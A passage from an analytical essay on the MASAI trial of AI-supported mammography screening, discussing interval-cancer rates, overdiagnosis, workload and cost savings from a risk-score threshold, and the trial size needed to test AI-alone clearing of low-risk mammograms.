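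The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, a difference of only about 11 women. The trial could show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure, but Gommers acknowledges in Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the trial was too small to show that AI-supported screening was better.

The published rates imply roughly 75 extra cancers found at screening and 11 fewer between rounds, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years without the extra detection. Nordic Life Science's *AI* describes them as mainly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Finding them early may spare women harsher treatment later, or it may lead to treatment for some cancers that would never have caused harm. The value of the extra detection depends on how many cancers are of each kind, and two years of follow-up is too short to determine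 that.

If standard screening takes two readings per woman, a 44% lower workload means 1.12 readings per woman, so the threshold sent about one mammogram in eight to a second reader. At the radiology experiment's $10 per reading, skipping the second reading for the rest saved about $8,800 per 1,000 women.

MASAI tested the whole system at once, so we can't tell from its results whether this was the best place for the threshold. The marks on the images may have produced most of the extra detection, while the risk score may have produced most of the saving. Screening might have found still more cancers if two readers had examined every woman's images with the same marks. If the second readings would have found another 0.2 cancers per 1,000 women, skipping them saved $44,000 for each cancer missed. To estimate how many cancers the second readings would have found, a trial would have to keep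 the marks in both groups and randomise only the second reading.

The results also don't support replacing double reading with single reading in general, which epocrates suggests may be viable, because the mammograms with the highest risk still had two readers. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the AI never cleared a woman alone. In the terms of the delegation models, the risk score determined how much checking each mammogram got, and people still made the decisions.

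A trial in which the AI alone clears low-risk mammograms would need about 500,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in interval cancers from 1.76 to 2.0 per 1,000 women. The whole trial would be ten times the size of MASAI. MASAI's records could provide a first estimate of the added misses much sooner. Any cancer that the single radiologist found in a low-risk mammogram is one that the AI would have missed if it had cleared the mammogram without a radiologist. Counting these cancers and the mammograms at each risk score would show how many misses each possible threshold would add and how many readings it would save.
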